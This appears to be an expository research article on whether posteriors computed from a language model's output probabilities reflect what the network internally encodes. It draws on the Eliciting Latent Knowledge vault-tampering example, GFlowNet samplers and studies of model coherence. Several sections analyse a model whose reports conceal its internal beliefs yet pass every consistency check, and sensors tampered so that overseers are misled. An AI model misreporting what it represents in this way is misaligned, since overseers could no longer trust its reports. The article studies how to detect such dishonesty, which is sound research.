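# Whether a posterior computed from a network's output probabilities reflects what the network knows

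## How does a neural network's output become a posterior?

Bayesian inference compares rival explanations of some data. It gives each explanation a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the explanation predicts the data. The revised probability is called the posterior. In some AI designs, the explanations are ordinary sentences and the probabilities come from a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. The accuracy of the posterior then depends on the accuracy of the network's probabilities.

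*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy case in which those numbers could mislead. A diamond sits in a vault, represented by a Python list, and a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code on it. Three sensors then report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but all three readings look normal because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and description. Roger and colleagues start from a language model that predicts such readings accurately, including tampered ones. That model has plausibly registered the tampering internally, but if asked why the readings look normal, it may still answer that the diamond is safe. The vault example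 comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which posed the general problem of getting a network to report facts that it encodes but the sensors miss.

Does a posterior computed from a network's output probabilities reflect what the network encodes about the world? When it doesn't, can training the network or examining its internal states directly give us a posterior that does?

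### Bayes' rule over sentences

Write $x$ for the data, here the three normal readings, and $z$ for a hypothesis, a candidate explanation in the form of a sentence. The prior $p(z)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability of seeing this data if the hypothesis holds. Bayes' rule multiplies them and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

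$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(x \mid z')\,p(z')}$$

With made-up numbers for the vault, the calculation runs like this:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of three normal readings | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.98 |
| The diamond is gone and the code altered the readings | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| The diamond is gone and the readings are accurate | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

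Tampering explains the readings almost as well as an intact diamond does, so its posterior probability is low only because its prior is low. Bayes' rule still gives it some probability. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) makes the same point with a run of even numbers. The simple rule "even numbers" and some more complicated rule could both have produced the run, so both keep some probability, though not the same amount.

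The weights matter most when someone wants a prediction. Let $y$ be the claim that a person who opens the vault will find a diamond. The averaged prediction asks each hypothesis for its own forecast and weights the forecasts by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x)$$

In the example this comes to 1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02, or 0.98.

A network can approximate such an average without anyone writing down a hypothesis. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences that each come from a newly generated artificial language. The best possible next-token predictor for that data weights each language by how well it explains the sequence so far, then averages the languages' predictions. Any weighing the trained network does is hidden inside it. The designs discussed here state the hypotheses in words, so people can inspect them, but this also requires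 a search through the possible sentences.

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but a program can't skip the gibberish without a way to find the sensible candidates. The sum in Bayes' rule includes a term for every candidate text, so nobody computes it exactly.

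The older workaround is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from candidate to candidate by small random changes, accepting or rejecting each change so that in the long run it visits every candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. It has to start afresh for every new question. Amortized inference does much of the work in advance by training a network on many questions, so that it can produce good candidates for a new one straight away. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, by Bengio and Hu, compares this to a scientist who spends two decades at school and then answers hard questions quickly. It also argues for keeping the model of the world separate from the machine that searches it. Amortized inference loses some generality. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) notes that existing methods typically suit one fixed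 statistical model or a narrow family, and that moving to a new family often means retraining.

### Training a sampler on a language model's scores

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) combines these pieces for text. A chain of reasoning $Z$ links a question $X$ to an answer $Y$ and serves as the hypothesis. In the paper's simplest example, $X$ is "The cat was hungry", $Y$ is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and $Z$ is the missing middle of the story, perhaps "She ate a mouse".

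An ordinary pretrained language model serves as the scorer, the network whose output probabilities supply the prior and the likelihood. One pass over the joined text gives $p_{LM}(XZY)$, the probability of the whole thing, and that number already contains both ingredients:

$$p_{LM}(Z \mid X, Y) = \frac{p_{LM}(Z \mid X)\,p_{LM}(Y \mid XZ)}{\sum_{Z'} p_{LM}(Z' \mid X)\,p_{LM}(Y \mid XZ')} \propto p_{LM}(XZY)$$

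The prior is the probability that the model would continue the question with this chain. The likelihood is the probability that it would then continue with this answer. Although a finished chain is easy to score, a good one is hard to generate because the model writes from left to right, and a middle sentence that follows naturally from the hungry cat may not lead to a sleepy cat.

Hu and colleagues use the objective of a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to train a second network, the sampler, to propose chains in proportion to their scores. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward (Bengio, Malkin and Jain, 2022). If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the objects it draws are samples from the posterior. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead favors whatever earns the most reward. Hu and colleagues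 tested both approaches by prompting a language model for random whole numbers between 0 and 100. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reward-maximizing method, taught the model to produce valid numbers but left their distribution badly skewed. GFlowNet training made the distribution nearly uniform, reducing its Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform to under 0.0001, compared with 3.37 before training.

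The sampler begins as a copy of the scorer. In each round of training it writes some chains, and others come from a version of it with altered randomness and from a store of past attempts, so that training covers more than the sampler's current habits. The scorer then scores them. Write $Z_i$ for a chain cut off after $i$ tokens, $q(Z_i)$ for the probability that the sampler writes exactly that much and stops, and $R(Z_i)$ for its score. With a little rearrangement, the quantity that training drives towards zero is

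$$\mathcal{L}(Z) = \sum_{i<j} \left( \log \frac{q(Z_j)}{q(Z_i)} - \log \frac{R(Z_j)}{R(Z_i)} \right)^2$$

If the scorer gives one version of a chain three times the score of another, the sampler should generate it three times as often. The method is practical because it uses only ratios, so the sum over all chains, which would be impossible to compute, cancels out. For a new question, the sampler receives only $X$ and draws several chains. The scorer computes $p_{LM}(Y \mid XZ)$ for each, and averaging or a majority vote gives the prediction.

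In the best-known experiment, the scorer and sampler were both versions of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The task was addition and subtraction with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time, so the chain had to break each problem into steps. Training used 1,000 problems with answers, plus 50 with worked steps, each with three or four numbers.

| Accuracy (%) | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (longer than in training) |
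|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 20 worked examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

These gains are large, but it's less clear that they come from sampling the posterior. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, Hu and colleagues report a log score of −11.72 for the correct three-step chain and −2.39 for a chain that merely repeats the problem without calling the calculator. A sampler that matched those scores would produce the repetition about 11,000 times for every correct chain. PPO did learn to repeat the problem, but the GFlowNet sampler mostly produced correct chains, so it can't have matched the scorer closely on problems like this one. Hu and colleagues credit its success to matching the whole distribution, which keeps the sampler from collapsing onto a single bad peak. That may be part of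 the reason, but the 50 worked examples look at least as important. Without them, accuracy on three-number problems fell from 95.2% to 22.6%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding good chains unaided.

They also acknowledge that, in general, the method improves inference but doesn't change the language model's knowledge, including its miscalibration. The slides for their 2024 talk list a "good" world model among the assumptions. In *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Bengio says that the approximation error, which is the distance between the sampler and its target, goes to zero as the network and its training time grow. More computing power therefore brings the sampler closer to the target scores but doesn't change those scores.

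### What came after

According to a short survey in *GFlowPO* (2026), later work has applied the same training to mathematics, puzzles and the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Some of this work still targets the posterior over reasoning chains, as *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) does for questions about images.

The largest systems, however, have swapped out half of the scorer. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a model to produce each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ in proportion to

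$$\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x, y))$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the original pretrained model, $r$ is a reward for the outcome, such as a correct final answer, and $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts. On mathematics benchmarks they report average gains of 10.0% over GRPO, a popular reward-maximizing method, and 5.1% over PPO. Training was fragile, though. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, counted 55 explosions in 421 steps of a FlowRL run and traced them to a small extra network that estimates the normalizing constant. They replaced it with an estimate from each batch of responses, and their version trained stably on models of up to 235 billion parameters.

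In Bayesian terms, the pretrained model's output probability still acts as the prior, and an external check (a known answer, a set of unit tests) replaces the likelihood. This is an improvement wherever a program can check the answer, because a bad chain can no longer score well just by being fluent. It helps little with the vault, because if tampering reaches every sensor, there is nothing left to check against, and the probability of tampering has to come from a network. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that relies on network probabilities in this way, the Scientist AI, in which one component proposes explanatory statements and another assigns probabilities to them.

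### What the calculation leaves out

Hu and colleagues build their posterior from a prior and a likelihood that are both output probabilities of the scorer. The sampler learns from the product of the two, and the final answer is another output probability. No step uses the scorer's internal states.

Those states are what the network computes on the way to an output. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. GPT-J has 28 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. From the last list for the latest token, the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits $\ell_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

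$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Suppose someone asks the model whether the diamond is in the vault, and YES gets a logit of 3 and NO a logit of 1. The margin, the difference between the two logits, is 2. YES is then e², or about 7.4, times as probable as NO, so its probability is 88% if only those two words are counted. Apart from a constant, each logit is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the final state, so the margin is too. The margin's weights are fixed and come from training the model to predict text. Anything the state encodes that those weights don't pick up has no effect on the margin.

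Researchers can try other weights by training a probe. They run a few thousand statements known to be true or false through the network, record its internal state at some layer for each one, and fit a small classifier to separate true from false. Then they test the classifier on new statements. They usually score it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. A high AUC means that the information is present in a form a simple classifier can read, but the network may or may not use it when it answers. Training a probe this way also requires labels. Roger and colleagues found that the vault was easy to classify for a model fine-tuned on the true answers, but people worry about the case where nobody has the true answers.

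Zhu and colleagues' method is a small exception among these systems, because the extra network that estimates the normalizing constant takes the model's averaged internal states for the question as input. That network only sets the overall scale, and when Liu and colleagues replaced its output with random noise, average accuracy did not fall (36.19% with noise, 35.61% without).

### Two standards of honesty

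Writers on this subject use "honest" in two senses, which causes much confusion. It can mean that an output matches what the network itself represents as probable (an honest report), or that it matches the ideal Bayesian posterior for a given prior and dataset (a posterior-faithful output). Bengio and colleagues use the second sense, for outputs that are "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", and they allow that even the ideal posterior can be mistaken if the prior is bad or there is too little data. They treat the possibility that outputs don't reflect internal beliefs as a separate problem, which their design only partly addresses.

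A network can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose a network reads the vault's code but misses the line that rewrites the print function. Its internal state represents the diamond as 95% likely to be in place, and it outputs 95%, so its report is honest. But the answer is far from posterior-faithful, because an ideal reasoner with the same prior and the same code would have accounted for that line and put the probability near zero.

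Suppose a dataset contains only the three readings, with the priors from the table above. The ideal posterior for an intact diamond is then 98%. Suppose also that the network was trained earlier on this vault's source code, and its internal state encodes that the diamond is gone. If it outputs 98%, the output is exactly posterior-faithful, but it conceals what the network represents. An honest report that the diamond is gone would have been more useful to someone who wanted to know about the diamond.

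The two standards also require different evidence. Checking whether an output is posterior-faithful requires knowing the ideal posterior, which is rarely possible outside small artificial problems. To tell whether it is an honest report, we need to find out what the network represents without relying on its answers, and for now that mostly means using probes.

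## What happens to the posterior when the scores are wrong?

Bayes' rule multiplies the scores it receives, so it multiplies their errors too. The effect is easiest to see with two hypotheses, because the normalizing sum is the same for both and cancels. Write $T$ for "someone tampered with the vault" and $N$ for "nobody did". Dividing Bayes' rule for $T$ by Bayes' rule for $N$ gives the odds form:

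$$\frac{p(T \mid x)}{p(N \mid x)} = \frac{p(T)}{p(N)} \times \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x \mid N)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$, so odds of 4 mean 80%.

Let $p$ stand for the probabilities that the network represents internally and $\hat{p}$ for the ones it reports. Suppose the scorer understates the likelihood of the data under tampering by a factor $k$, and everything else it reports is right. The right-hand side shrinks by a factor of $k$, so the posterior odds do too. Now suppose there are $n$ observations that are conditionally independent, meaning that for anyone who already knows whether tampering took place, one observation carries no further information about the next. Their likelihoods multiply. If the scorer makes the same understatement each time, then

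$$\frac{\hat{p}(T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)}{\hat{p}(N \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)} = \frac{1}{k^n} \times \frac{p(T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)}{p(N \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)}$$

### More evidence can make it worse

Suppose the vault keeps an access log, and one morning the log has a short gap in it. The network represents the prior probability of tampering as 0.2, and the probability of a gap on a given night as 0.9 if someone is tampering and 0.1 if nobody is. These numbers are invented. The prior odds of tampering are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A gap is 9 times as likely with tampering as without it, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69.

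The scorer, however, reports 0.09 where the network represents 0.9. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.09/0.1, or 0.9, and the reported posterior comes out at 0.18. Then the gap recurs on later nights:

| Nights with a gap | Posterior from represented probabilities | Reported posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 10 | >0.99 | 0.08 |

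If the diamond is always missing when there has been tampering, then after three nights the averaged prediction gives an 85% chance that the diamond is there, while the network's own representation gives less than 1%.

The two columns move in opposite directions because the understatement (a factor of 10) is slightly larger than the evidence (a factor of 9). With $k = 3$, each gap would still count in favor of tampering, but more weakly, and the reported posterior would reach 0.87 after three nights. So more data makes the reported posterior worse unless the evidence factor is larger than the understatement.

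An error in the prior is much less dangerous. Suppose the scorer reports the likelihoods correctly but understates the prior odds tenfold. After one night the reported posterior is again 0.18. After three it is 0.95, because the prior enters the calculation once and the likelihood enters every night. (The exception is a reported prior of exactly zero, which no evidence can move.)

The error is raised to the power $n$ only if it repeats. A scorer that scores three nights of log as a single text might understate the likelihood of the whole text by a factor of 10 rather than 1,000, and the reported posterior would then also be 0.95. But a scorer that lowers the score for each separate sign of tampering would produce the full effect.

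### A perfect sampler copies the error

Hu and colleagues' sampler learns to propose hypotheses in proportion to their scores. Write $R(z) = \hat{p}(z)\,\hat{p}(x \mid z)$ for the score of a hypothesis and $q(z)$ for the probability that the sampler writes it. Perfect training means that $q(z)/q(z') = R(z)/R(z')$ for every pair of hypotheses. Since the sampler's probabilities must sum to one, only one distribution qualifies:

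$$q(z) = \frac{\hat{p}(z)\,\hat{p}(x \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} \hat{p}(z')\,\hat{p}(x \mid z')}$$

This is the reported posterior, and it doesn't include the represented probabilities $p$. After three nights of gaps, a perfect sampler would write "someone tampered with the vault" in 15% of its draws, whether or not the scorer's internal states represented a 15% probability of tampering. Scorers with identical outputs train identical samplers, even if their internal states are opposite.

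No measure of the sampler's convergence can therefore show whether the scorer's probabilities reflect what the network knows. A low training loss, or close agreement between separate training runs, shows only that the sampler has reached its target. Stopping training early can even produce a better sampler. In the arithmetic experiment, the scorer could rate a repetition of the problem above a correct chain, so training the sampler to match its target more closely would presumably have made it worse.

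In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a language model to take in evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian, and others looked like learned rules of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian computation from the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that those probabilities describe the world inaccurately, which fits the derivation above, since Bayes' rule is optimal only when its inputs are right.

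### Random and systematic errors

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it easier to see when errors cancel. Each gap in the log adds ln 9, about 2.20, to the log-odds of tampering, and the misreport subtracts ln 10, about 2.30, each time. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of nights, so the amount subtracted always exceeds the amount added.

Random errors add up more slowly. Suppose each night's error in the log likelihood ratio is independent of the others, averages zero and has a typical size of 2.30. After $n$ nights the evidence totals $2.20n$, but the total error is typically only $2.30\sqrt{n}$. After three nights the evidence is 6.6 and the typical error is 4.0, so the reported posterior could easily be far off. After 100 nights the evidence is 220 and the typical error is 23, so the error hardly matters.

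Random errors in log scores don't cancel out across hypotheses. Suppose a search covers ten thousand poor candidates, and each one's log score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.30. An error of +4 multiplies a score by 55, while an error of −4 divides it by 55, which subtracts less than the original score. The errors therefore raise the average score about 14-fold. The poor candidates' combined weight grows by roughly that factor, while a single good candidate typically gains nothing. A noisy scorer therefore gives too much posterior weight to bad explanations as a group, and the problem gets worse as the noise grows.

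Asking the same question in several wordings and averaging the answers reduces random error, but not systematic error that every wording shares. A constant offset in the margin between YES and NO is a shared error. If it lowers the margin by 2.30, it divides the odds of YES by ten, no matter how many wordings are averaged.

### What consistency checks can prove

Researchers cannot look up the probabilities a model represents, so many check its reports against one another. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to one, and the prior, likelihood and posterior should satisfy Bayes' rule. Researchers can run these checks without knowing the correct answers, which makes the checks attractive for questions about hidden facts.

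If a check fails because no single distribution could yield all the reports, they can't all be correct. If the network represents a single coherent distribution, at least one report also misstates what it represents. But the network may not represent one. Its internal states could encode incompatible probabilities for a claim and its negation, and reports that matched both would then be incoherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It used sAwMIL, a method that classifies a model's internal activations, to estimate the probabilities that statements are true, false or neither. For any model and subject, at most 0.206% of cases satisfied all four coherence conditions. A rate near zero isn't surprising, because the test allowed almost no rounding error, but the result shows that reading internal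 states doesn't guarantee coherent probabilities.

Passing every check establishes much less. Let $Q(z, x)$ be any joint distribution over hypotheses and data, and suppose the scorer takes all its answers from $Q$:

$$\hat{p}(z) = \sum_x Q(z,x), \qquad \hat{p}(x) = \sum_z Q(z,x), \qquad \hat{p}(x \mid z) = \frac{Q(z,x)}{\hat{p}(z)}, \qquad \hat{p}(z \mid x) = \frac{Q(z,x)}{\hat{p}(x)}$$

Multiplying out the two conditional probabilities gives

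$$\hat{p}(x \mid z)\,\hat{p}(z) = Q(z,x) = \hat{p}(z \mid x)\,\hat{p}(x)$$

which is Bayes' rule. Summing over $z$ gives $\sum_z \hat{p}(z)\,\hat{p}(x \mid z) = \hat{p}(x)$, the law of total probability. Every other identity of probability theory holds as well, because each one holds for all distributions and $Q$ is a distribution. The proof never mentions the distribution $P$ that the network represents, so $Q$ can be as far from $P$ as one likes.

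The tampering example is a case of this. For a single night, the two joint distributions are:

| | Represented ($P$) | Reported ($Q$) |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, gap in the log | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| Tampering, no gap | 0.020 | 0.182 |
| No tampering, gap in the log | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| No tampering, no gap | 0.720 | 0.720 |

Both columns sum to one and pass every check. Someone with records from many similar vaults could still find the misreport, because the overall chance of a gap is about 10% under $Q$ and 26% under $P$. But that test relies on outside data, and a different misreport would pass it. Suppose the scorer gives "the recorder is faulty" the same prior and likelihoods that the network represents for tampering. Its forecasts of the log then exactly match those of the represented distribution, for any number of nights, while its reported probability of tampering can be arbitrarily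 low. Detecting this would take other evidence, such as opening the vault, or comparing the scorer's probability for a fact with its probability that somebody would assert that fact.

Probabilities can be coherent without reflecting any knowledge. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a probability of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, which is coherent but wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) points out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question also passes several tests. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) applies 12,000 tests to small models that answer questions about a text by giving a probability for each option. The 21 models tested scored between 56.5 and 83.9 for coherence. A dummy that ignored the text and spread its probability evenly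 over the options scored 89.4, while getting 39.8% of the answers right.

In the Scientist AI, as *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) describes it, the training objective for the component that assigns probabilities penalizes inconsistency among explanations. By the proof above, this penalty can only push the reports towards some coherent distribution. The right one has to be determined by the rest of the objective, whose unique optimum is the Bayesian posterior. Even at that optimum, the reports are guaranteed to match the posterior but not to be honest.

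### How coherent are language models?

Early tests found plenty of incoherence, and it had a pattern. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then put the answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

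Expressions with as many plus signs as minus signs came out near zero, while those with extra plus signs came out positive, by an amount that grew with the number of extra signs. People show the same pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

A pull towards 50% would explain this. In the model of human judgment that Zhu and Griffiths favor, someone with an underlying probability $\theta$ draws $N$ mental samples, combines them with a prior of strength $\beta$, and on average reports

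$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

The constant on the right cancels when the plus and minus signs balance, and accumulates when they don't. With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, a represented 0.9 becomes a reported 0.82 and a represented 0.1 becomes 0.18. For the vault, this distortion would cut the likelihood ratio from 9 to about 4.6. The reported posterior after three nights would be 0.97 instead of 0.99, so this systematic error does little harm. In this account, the underlying probabilities are coherent and only the reports are distorted. Zhu and Griffiths don't test that. When they connect the account to language models, they assume in a footnote that the models report their underlying probabilities truthfully.

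Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, came closer to the calculation in question because they used token probabilities for the prior, the likelihood and the posterior. In one item, they measured the probabilities a model assigns to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the end of a sentence about the speaker's favorite author, before and after the speaker mentions a preference for social observers. The change in log-odds is the observed update. They also measured the probability the model assigns to the remark after each author's name. The log of the ratio of these two probabilities is the update that Bayes' rule requires. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed and required updates over 6,460 combinations of authors (or other classes), evidence and conversation history.

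| Model | Coefficient | Slope (1 is ideal) | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 billion parameters | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14.8 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Across five model families, the coefficient rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). That is encouraging, but a correlation doesn't measure scale, and the slopes are all below one half. At Llama's slope, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 multiplies the odds by only about 2.7. The cause is unclear. The direct posteriors may shift too little, or the likelihoods may be too extreme, and noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope. The cause matters for a system that builds its posterior from likelihoods, because extreme likelihoods would make it overconfident.

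All the models in this test were pretrained only and had fewer than 15 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues also caution that token probability is a proxy for a model's credence. *BASIL* (2025), which tests whether models update rationally when a user pushes a view, explicitly avoids assuming that the probabilities it elicits match any internal state. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) computes the same coefficient for beliefs stated in words and for beliefs read by a linear probe. It describes the coefficient as a measure of self-consistency, and the coefficient cannot measure more than that for either kind of belief.

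Updates can also reduce accuracy. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found that models' probabilities were often better before the models saw extra information than afterwards.

### Tests that need no likelihoods

A different kind of test uses only predictions. Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 patients and the order of the patients doesn't matter. A Bayesian can predict patient 51's result directly, or first make up results for some later patients, drawing them from the current predictions, and then predict patient 51's. Averaged over many sets of made-up results, the second prediction must match the first, because made-up data adds no information. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

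Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 predict as a Bayesian would. Given 50 biased coin flips in the prompt, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated 25 more flips, although GPT-4 often didn't. When they generated 100 more, results outside that range became frequent. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version with patients' symptoms and diagnoses written as text. If a model fails, no choice of prior and likelihood would reproduce its predictions, so they don't come from a consistent posterior, at least for that data.

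These failures may be less serious than they seem. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) traces the dependence on order to how transformers encode position, and argues that predictions are close to Bayesian when averaged over orderings. A system that can shuffle its data and query the model many times could use this averaging to reduce the problem, but it does little for a system that queries the model only once.

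*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. These have only a few possible answers, so it could read the model's exact probability for each one instead of estimating it from samples. As the model answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context, the probabilities drifted at first, violating the martingale property. The paper calls the exact probabilities "internal beliefs". They have no sampling noise, but they are still output probabilities, so the coherent-misreport proof applies to them unchanged.

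He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a related fault in written reasoning. If a reasoner could predict the direction of its next change of mind, it should have changed its mind already. So they took a model's confidence at the start of its reasoning and at the end, as graded by another model, and regressed the change on the starting value:

$$b_{\text{end}} - b_{\text{start}} = \beta_1\, b_{\text{start}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

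For a Bayesian, $\beta_1$ should be zero. He and colleagues found that it was commonly positive in event forecasting, in debates about values and in predicting which papers a conference would accept, which means that the models' reasoning tended to strengthen whatever view they first leaned towards. They measured expressed belief because they regard measuring internal belief as an unsolved problem.

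### Does coherence go with accuracy?

The proof shows that coherent reports can be false, but perhaps they seldom are in practice. Paleka and colleagues tested this with forecasting questions whose answers became known after the models were trained. They measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. A model fails a check if its inconsistency is at least as bad as giving two exclusive outcomes a total probability of 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on 58% of prediction-market questions and 52% of questions drawn from news articles.

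Models that were more consistent about conditional probabilities also forecast better. The correlation between inconsistency on the conditional probability check and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of forecasts, was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check was a much weaker guide to forecasting accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues note that better models may just be better at both consistency and forecasting.

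They then tried to use this link to improve forecasts. A program took forecasts from GPT-4o mini, generated logically related questions, and adjusted the forecasts to remove the inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks that the program used, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks, or reliably more accurate. So the correlation across models doesn't provide a reliable way to improve a single model, and a developer who trained on consistency could get a better consistency score without getting better probabilities.

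More recent models are much more coherent when they answer related questions in one conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that someone holding the stated probabilities would accept and be certain to lose on. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios yielded a Dutch book for almost every model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues attribute the drop to the model being able to see its earlier answers. It can then make the next number fit the first, whether or not the first was a misreport.

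They also found that reasoning models handle the arithmetic of Bayes' rule well. In an invented world of protein classes, where the prompt supplied the prior and every distribution needed to calculate the likelihoods, reasoning models came close to the exact posterior. In a game of twenty questions about animals, the models had to judge the likelihoods themselves and were tested on whether their posteriors agreed with those judgments. Without reasoning, the posteriors soon stopped agreeing. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. As the multiplication becomes reliable, the inputs become the main source of error.

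### Noise or persistent error?

Potash ran the test closest to the Scientist AI's calculation, and separated random errors from persistent ones. In one item, three news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. In separate calls, a model gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. The right answers fit together:

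$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

The gap in log-odds between the model's direct answer and its own weighted average measures how incoherent the model is. Potash asked some items in three wordings. If the gap scatters around zero as the wording changes, the model is noisy, but if it stays on one side of zero, the model's judgments conflict.

| Model | Average gap, one wording | Noise from rewording | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
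|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but much more of Gemini's persists, so averaging over wordings would help GLM more. The estimates of persistence come from 83 instances and have wide intervals. Still, the gaps are modest. A gap of 0.3 changes the odds by a factor of about 1.35, compared with 10 in the tampering example. For the two most coherent models, the average gap was under two percentage points.

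The persistent gaps mostly varied from item to item and had little common direction. No fixed correction would remove them, as Potash notes, and a system that averages over explanations inherits them. But because the errors differ in direction, they might partly cancel when a system combines many separate pieces of evidence, which would make them less harmful than a consistent bias against one hypothesis.

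Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the true probability, so a large gap was a useful warning. But splitting the question into parts and taking the weighted average was more accurate than the direct answer on only 39–49% of instances, depending on the model. A small gap is also weak evidence of honesty, since a model that understated the same hypothesis in both calculations would show no gap.

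### Looking beyond the reports

A model's decisions can reveal information that its reported probabilities leave out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate contexts, for the probability of a disease and for a decision. If the reported probability reflects all the relevant information the model has, someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the disease from the decision. In their four medical settings, the decisions carried extra information, though not much for the strongest models.

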